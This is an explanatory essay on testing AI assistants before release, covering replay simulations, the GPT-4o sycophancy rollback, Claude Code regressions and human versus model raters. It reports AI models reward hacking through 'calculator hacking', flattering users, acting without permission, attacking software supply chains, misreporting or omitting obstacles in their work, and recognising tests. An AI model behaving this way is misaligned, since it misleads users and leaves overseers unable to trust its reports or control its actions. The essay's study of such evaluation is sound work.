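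Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases gave 27 changes in rate to forecast. Thirteen of these changes were by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation forecast the right direction for 12 of the 13 and the Challenging Prompts for 7, about as many as expected by chance. Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

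A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would be as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, did surprisingly well. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better than the simpler forecast's on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

The simulation did come closer than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor on all 11, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. Still, developers want a test that can warn them of changes, which a forecast of no change can never do.

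To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the errors from the simulation, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since corrected this.

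### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 showed a new behavior in which it used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking. Someone who asked for the monthly payment on a loan might think the model had looked up current interest rates when it had only multiplied some numbers.

People have to imagine a fault like this before they can write a test for it. In replay, the candidate model writes new answers to requests from an older model's conversations, so replay can reveal the fault even if the older model's answers don't contain it. It needs only ordinary requests that trigger the fault and an audit that detects it. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, the audit detected calculator hacking, so OpenAI says the method would have exposed it before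 release.

That is plausible, but it rests on one success, with a fault the company already knew about. Calculator hacking was also the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1, which made it relatively easy to find. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" of how sensitive the audit is.

The method then underestimated how common the same fault would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a fall from 11 cases per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast.

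### Whether a model can recognise a test

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in tests than it does with users. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% in each group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py were common signs of a test.

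They also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work. It appeared in 0.12% of the real conversations and 0.08% of the simulated ones. In tests designed to tempt a model into scheming or reward hacking, it appeared in 62% and 76%. This supports the use of real conversations, though later models may detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

### Conversations that outsiders can use

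Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations, but independent researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often each would misbehave after release. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

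In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that the public conversations also brought out GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate. But their forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with agents, such as claiming to have finished a job, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting, so they offer few chances to observe an agent at work.

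Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for cases where a model concealed its uncertainty.

### Where replay falls short

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a fault occurs at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of containing it, and a 95% chance requires about 600,000 messages. A service that answers ten million messages a day would produce the fault about 50 times daily. For rarer faults that could do serious harm, the company still relies on tests that deliberately provoke them.

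Old conversations can also become a poor guide to new ones. People ask different things of a more capable model, and their requests change with the news, the season and the available tools. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. The team now thinks that using only the most recent conversations would have worked better.

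The simulation also stops after the assistant's first reply. In early experiments, simulating more of the conversation didn't clearly improve the forecasts, but it would matter for the shop's narrow refund fix, where the first reply is only a question.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. Testing a candidate on live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to prevent. The researchers therefore took 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff and had a second model simulate the results of the candidate's commands. A third model then compared a real and a simulated record of each task. At first it mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original record, a copy of the code, and past tool results.

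OpenAI later used this kind of simulation on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many warnings of severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. A fault that occurs in one task in 18,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model in simulated cyberattacks and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack other people's software supply chains without authorisation. These results are compatible, because a model can behave better in everyday coding but worse when a task gives it the means and a reason to attack.

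OpenAI invented the method, chose the behaviours, supplied the conversations and used its own models as graders. Registering forecasts limits how far a company can present its results too favourably, and the team did publish unfavourable results. It also disclosed that it had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates wrongly, which had made the simulation look better than it was. But outsiders can't rerun the main comparison without the private conversations.

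### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 describes faults that would be hard to find by replaying conversations. Three changes caused them, and testing failed in a different way for each.

Before Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, its tests showed slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. The tests couldn't show how much quality users would give up for speed, and complaints later led Anthropic to reverse the change.

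The bug that Anthropic introduced on 26 March, which kept erasing the assistant's earlier reasoning, came with no such warning. It passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and a trial by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and most tests don't leave a session idle that long.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to reproduce. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tried the version that customers had. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which missed the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer found it when running on Opus 4.7 with access to the related code, but that model was released three weeks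 after the bug.

Replaying old conversations would probably have missed this fault too. The model was working as before, but the software around it was sending it less of its earlier reasoning, and a replay that sent each saved conversation straight to the model would have bypassed that software. To catch the fault, a replay would have had to run the whole product and imitate an hour's pause.

Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested the line for several weeks and found no regressions.

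While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect, using a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic says the instruction lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt.

A drop that small is easy to miss. If the assistant normally completed 70% of its tasks and the change lowered this to 67%, a simple comparison would need about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used or give a margin of error, so chance may account for part of the 3%.

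### Why the complaints were hard to read

The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked to Anthropic like a vague, general decline. At first, neither its own tests nor its own everyday use reproduced the problems.

An average can hide a serious fault. Suppose users are unhappy with 10% of sessions, and a bug raises this to 20% in idle sessions, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%. To detect that reliably, a developer would need about 15,000 sessions from before the change and as many from after it. About 200 of each would be enough if she compared only idle sessions, but she would first have to suspect that the fault was there.

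Detailed records helped more than general impressions. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's independent analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

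Users complain about some faults only much later. InfoQ quotes a user who pointed out that people working with the assistant notice a drop in quality and can correct it. In an automated process, the damage may stay hidden for several tasks.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Any change that might make the assistant less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual rollout. If the company chooses the first users at random, engineers can compare those users' complaints with everyone else's.

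Not everyone accepted Anthropic's explanation. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning mainly to save money. Another user claimed that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to abandon its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than its predecessors and needed less help with long tasks, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). But it sometimes went ahead without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done more often than the previous version.

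Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reports that Jain also described a trade-off between the model's persistence and the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

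Unlike the forecasts for GPT-5.4, these test results can't be compared with what users later experienced, because users never got the model. In general, a company that wants to check its tests has plenty of evidence about harmful candidates that passed but hardly any about harmless ones it rejected.

OpenAI still released other models that autumn, including the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra in October. The company says this model is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within its task and admit what it couldn't do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), nearly two months after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

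Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra again found a problem with honest reporting. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI released it anyway and is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Early tests also showed that the model was easier to persuade to break its rules, and OpenAI adjusted which requests the model refuses. A company that finds a fault may therefore withhold the model, repair it or release it with a warning, depending on its acceptance rule.

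According to OpenAI's safety report, cited by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If this trend continues, good results in artificial tests will become weaker evidence of good behaviour with users.

### Which faults to expect after release

A developer can reasonably expect tests to reveal a fault that occurs often with requests people already make, if the tests run the same software as the product. GPT-5.4's false statements about its tools were this kind of fault. Forecasts of how often users will meet such a fault are rougher, and the calculator hacking result is a reason to be especially suspicious of a forecast that the fault will almost disappear.

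A random sample may contain no rare states, so these need a different approach. Testers can create some deliberately, by leaving a session idle overnight or asking the shop's assistant about a gift with no order number. But somebody has to think of each case first, and often a customer encounters it before the testers think of it. Once the shop knows about the gift case, it can add it to the tests in minutes.

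As the number of changes grows, their interactions quickly become too numerous to test. Ten separate lines in a prompt form 45 pairs, and including or omitting each line gives 1,024 possible prompts. Anthropic's method of removing one line at a time would need only 11 tests, one with the full prompt and one without each line. It would find a line that causes harm in combination with others. But if either of two lines caused the same harm on its own, removing just one would change nothing, so the tests would miss both.

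Tests also miss qualities that nobody measures. OpenAI's 20 behaviours don't include code quality or general flattery, which was the fault in its GPT-4o update. The company says the simulation could measure any property of a model's answers, so it could add both, but somebody would first have to decide that they mattered. The 25-word limit on Claude Code's answers would have looked like a success in a test that measured only their length.

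## What do human evaluators add?

People who read an assistant's answers may notice faults that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI said a new version of GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its test scores were good and the users who had tried it liked it, but began withdrawing it three days later.

### How the flattering update got through

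The update combined the new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including attempts to make better use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new signal can have this effect without much weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.66. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, and training begins to favour it.

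Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, use the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT. Engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and over the top in validating users.

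Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the testers had no measurement to weigh against the A/B result, because OpenAI didn't yet test for sycophancy before releases, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

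OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's impressions. It trusted the users instead, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, and a company that held back every update that bothered somebody might release very little. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer HH, because the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

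| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing HH |
| Friday 25 April | The release reaches everyone |
| Sunday 27 April | After a weekend of complaints, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | All users are back on an older version, and OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
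| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account and promises to let qualitative concerns block a release |

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but training may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

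The rollback also left part of the problem in place. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose not to go back further because that would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG had reached users a month earlier, so OpenAI's review, including any hands-on testing of GG, had not kept a sycophantic version out.

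The episode is good evidence that testers can notice something the metrics miss, but it doesn't show how often their misgivings are right. To measure that, a company would have to record every objection before release, including objections to updates that turned out well, and compare them with what users later experienced.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI turned the testers' vague impression into a measurement. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

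Training targeted the score on the fixed test, so the fall there isn't surprising. The live results are more persuasive because they come from a random sample of answers to real users. But if OpenAI used the same automated grader for training and for the live measurement, any flattery the grader didn't detect would be missed in both.

OpenAI then worked with more than 170 outside psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers or advised on the company's definitions of good and bad behaviour. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations.

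| Type of conversation | Undesired answers, judged by clinicians (updated GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o) | Acceptable answers, scored automatically (earlier GPT-5 → updated GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores imply that unacceptable answers fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, much more than the clinicians found. This gap doesn't prove that the automated scores overstated the improvement, because the two methods used different baseline models and may have used different conversations. Another possible cause is that OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, which would help the model most on a test that follows those guides closely.

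OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release. By October 2026 it had retired GPT-4o and consulted more than 80 licensed experts on a new benchmark, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also cites independent evidence of improvement from researchers at City University of New York and King's College London, who found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and from the nonprofit lab Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions.

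It's harder to tell whether a tester's impression could now stop a release. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its behaviour, but that model had done badly in internal tests. The promise made after GPT-4o matters most when the tests look good and only the testers object. Commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

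### Liking an answer and judging it

The A/B test and the hands-on test of HH gave opposite results because the A/B test measured which version users liked and came back to, while the hands-on testers compared HH's behaviour with OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Users did like HH, so both results could be correct.

An experiment on emotional support shows the difference more clearly. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers measured how much each answer comforted the writer, offered another way to see the situation, and endorsed the writer's view of events and of other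 people.

Both the friend and the therapist offered more comfort than the model did without instructions. But the friend endorsed the writer's view more often and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist endorsed it less often and offered more. Someone furious with her sister might get warm replies from both, but only the therapist would encourage her to reconsider.

Ordinary raters considered the versions about equally helpful and desirable. When asked to identify answers that endorsed the writer's view, they found, by majority vote, only 60% of the cases that both clinically trained raters had found, and correctly cleared 86% of the answers that did not endorse it. At those rates, if 30 of 100 answers endorsed the writer's view, ordinary raters would find 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. Chi and colleagues found that two language models used as judges agreed substantially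 with the clinically trained raters.

User ratings also miss harm to people outside the conversation, because those people never rate the answers. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict (The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*).

What people say they want from AI may also differ from what satisfies them when they use it. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which the value people most often said they wanted from AI was truthfulness. Yet participants in Naveed and Fain's own experiment were less satisfied with the version that put accuracy first.

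Users' opinions are still useful. The kitchen shop should ask customers whether a reply was clear, and ask an employee who knows the refund policy whether it was correct.

### How to run a human evaluation

Raters need written criteria, because otherwise one may mark an answer for accuracy and another for politeness. Criteria work best when they are specific, such as whether the assistant asked how the product broke. Chi and colleagues had raters decide whether a behaviour was present before rating its severity from 1 to 4, which distinguishes a rater who missed a problem from one who disagreed about how bad it was. Giving raters more options doesn't always help. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to rate long answers to clinical questions, found that a "partially agree" option made ratings more variable without adding anything useful.

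Comparing two versions side by side is often easier than scoring each one. The comparison should be blind, so raters don't know which version produced which answer, and the order should vary in case raters favour the first answer. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation received the original request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. They also had to explain their choices in detail, which helps a developer see what to fix.

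Several raters should judge each case independently. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%. Adding raters won't correct an error they all tend to make, such as mistaking endorsement for kindness.

The shop also needs to know how far its raters agree. Suppose two colleagues separately mark 100 answers, and each calls 90 good and 10 bad. They both call 84 good and 4 bad, and disagree on the other 12. They agree on 88%, which sounds impressive, but two people who marked 90% of answers good at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

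κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The colleagues' score is low because at least one of them called 16 answers bad, but both called only four of those bad. If each had called half the answers good and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 50% and κ would have been 0.76.

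Other statistics treat chance differently. Randolph's kappa, which *CQA-Eval* uses, assumes that a random rater would choose each category equally often, so it gives 0.76 in both cases. Gwet's AC1, another common choice, gives 0.85 in the first case. The same 100 answers can therefore produce an agreement score of 0.33, 0.76 or 0.85, so a score means little unless the evaluators name the statistic. The most useful step for the shop is to have the colleagues discuss the 12 answers they disagreed on. They may find that the criteria don't cover gifts.

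A rater can also give the same answer different ratings at different times. CQA-Eval had people rate some answers twice to measure this, and recorded how long each rating took and how confident the rater was.

The emotional support study, which used ordinary raters, showed that specialised work needs specialist evaluators. But even specialists will judge only what a form covers if all they do is fill it in, so some testing should be open-ended, like OpenAI's "vibe checks", to let testers follow up anything odd. A tester who feels that something is wrong should save the conversation and try to describe the problem, so that a colleague can check whether it happens again. Once they can name the fault, they can add it to the written criteria and count how often it occurs, as OpenAI eventually did with sycophancy.

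### Raters at Google Search

Google has used human evaluators in this way since long before today's chatbots existed. Google (2008) described carefully trained evaluators who rated search results individually or compared whole pages of results side by side. The company also ran live experiments on a small fraction of searches.

Google uses much the same procedure today. In a side-by-side experiment, raters see results with and without a proposed change, and say which they prefer and why. In a live experiment, Google usually starts by giving the change to 0.1% of people, then compares their clicks and abandoned searches with those of a control group. Experienced engineers and analysts review the data and decide whether to launch the change.

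Google's latest counts, in *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, are for 2023. Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives the figures for an earlier year.

| | Earlier year | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests | 130,336 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 18,015 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | 9,800 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 1,653 | 4,781 |

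Google ran about 11 side-by-side experiments per launch in the earlier year and 26 in 2023, while live experiments fell from about six per launch to between three and four. Raters therefore seem to have become more important relative to live tests, although Google may have changed how it counts. The numbers measure how much Google tests but not how many bad changes the tests stopped.

Google uses raters' scores to measure the quality of search results and to help decide whether to launch a change. The scores don't directly change where a page appears, so a rater who misjudges one website slightly distorts a test but doesn't push that website down the results. Google also receives millions of searches every day that nobody has made before. Raters can't judge those results one by one, but they can help choose a system that will probably handle them well. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal affected GPT-4o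 more directly.

### When a model can do the judging

Evaluation would be much cheaper if another language model could do most of the human evaluators' work. Several recent studies have compared model judges with people on tasks ranging from checking answers to assessing professional work.

In *RouterWorld* (2026), six experts marked answers to questions that mostly had one correct answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people decided whether a chatbot's answer broke a particular rule. The human ratings for *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, covered several languages. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five raters looked for distorted accounts of history. In the table, κ and AC1 measure agreement beyond chance, and r is a correlation. The figures are comparable only within a row.

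| Study | People with one another | Model judges with people |
|---|---|---|
| *RouterWorld* | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.84, with the majority of six |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 66% |
| *M-GATE* | r = 0.71 | r = 0.65 for one judge and one person, 0.78 for averages of three |
| *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* | AC1 = 0.56 | AC1 = 0.72, between the two majorities |

Model judges come close to the level of agreement between people in all five studies and appear to exceed it in the last two. But those two studies favour the models because they compare them with a majority or an average, which contains less noise than one person's opinion. Suppose five people and a model each judge answers correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Any two of the people will agree 68% of the time, but the model will agree with their majority about 77% of the time, even though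 it is no better than any of them.

The same correction changes the M-GATE result. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.71, the average ratings of two separate groups of three people should correlate at about 0.88. The three models' average rating correlated at only 0.78 with the three people's average. The models also agreed with one another (0.83) more than with people (0.65), which suggests that they share some errors. Adding a second model judge is therefore a weaker check than adding a person.

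Other results are less encouraging for model judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), small models run on local computers disagreed with nine people. The average correlation among those people was 0.967, so human inconsistency is unlikely to explain the disagreement. On clinical questions, *CQA-Eval* cites one study in which experts agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 75% of the time, and another that found much lower agreement in dietetics and mental health. A small model used in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons of professional work (72%), but with so few comparisons the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

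People aren't always right when they disagree with a model. OpenAI used a model with web access to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and people agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did (OpenAI). This is believable because looking up dozens of facts is tedious, but the staff were checking their own company's tool.

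A developer can therefore use a model judge for much of the routine marking once its marks have matched people's on that task, and should check it again when the task or the judge changes. Models can also search for faults that nobody has listed, as OpenAI's automated audit did with calculator hacking. But a team that relied only on models would have no way to notice a fault that all the models tend to miss.

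### Objections to human evaluation

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. Each GDPval comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so having three experts compare two versions on all 220 tasks in its public set would take more than 660 hours, or about 16 people working for a week. A company that updates its model every five hours could not do this for every update. It could have people review a random sample and the cases on which model judges disagree, and save a full evaluation for larger releases. This is much less of a problem for the kitchen shop, where two colleagues could read 30 changed answers in about an hour.

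Critics also point out that people are inconsistent. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers agreed on 71% to 77% of them, according to OpenAI. If they had called half the answers undesirable, κ would be only about 0.42 to 0.54. Clearer criteria and more raters can reduce the inconsistency, and the high agreement in RouterWorld suggests that it's small when questions have definite answers. Some disagreement remains because professionals have different views about what a good answer is, and a model judge that always gave the same verdict would only hide it.

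Ordinary users and untrained raters do tend to prefer fluent or flattering answers. Training and blind comparison help, but trained people can still miss flattery or fail to name it. OpenAI says its own experts saw HH's problem partly as a matter of tone. Raters are more likely to notice flattery when they are asked something specific, such as whether the answer endorses the user's view of somebody else, than when they are asked which answer is better.

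Human evaluation is hardest to defend for long tasks done by agents. A rater can read a refund conversation in two minutes, but an agent may run hundreds of commands and then summarise its work in a paragraph. A rater who reads only that summary may well approve the work even if the summary is false. OpenAI warns that models can learn during training to trick fallible graders. Checking everything isn't realistic either. At ten minutes each, the 54,000 simulated coding tasks that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra would take 9,000 hours to read.

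People can instead design tasks for which they already know what an honest agent should report. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, so any model that claimed to describe a chart had to be making it up. Its older model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model. When OpenAI disabled the tools needed for web browsing tasks, the rates were 61% and 11%. Evaluators need to read very little to score these tests, but each test checks only for a kind of dishonesty that somebody has already imagined. Neither human raters nor model judges reliably catch an unfamiliar fault halfway through a long task.
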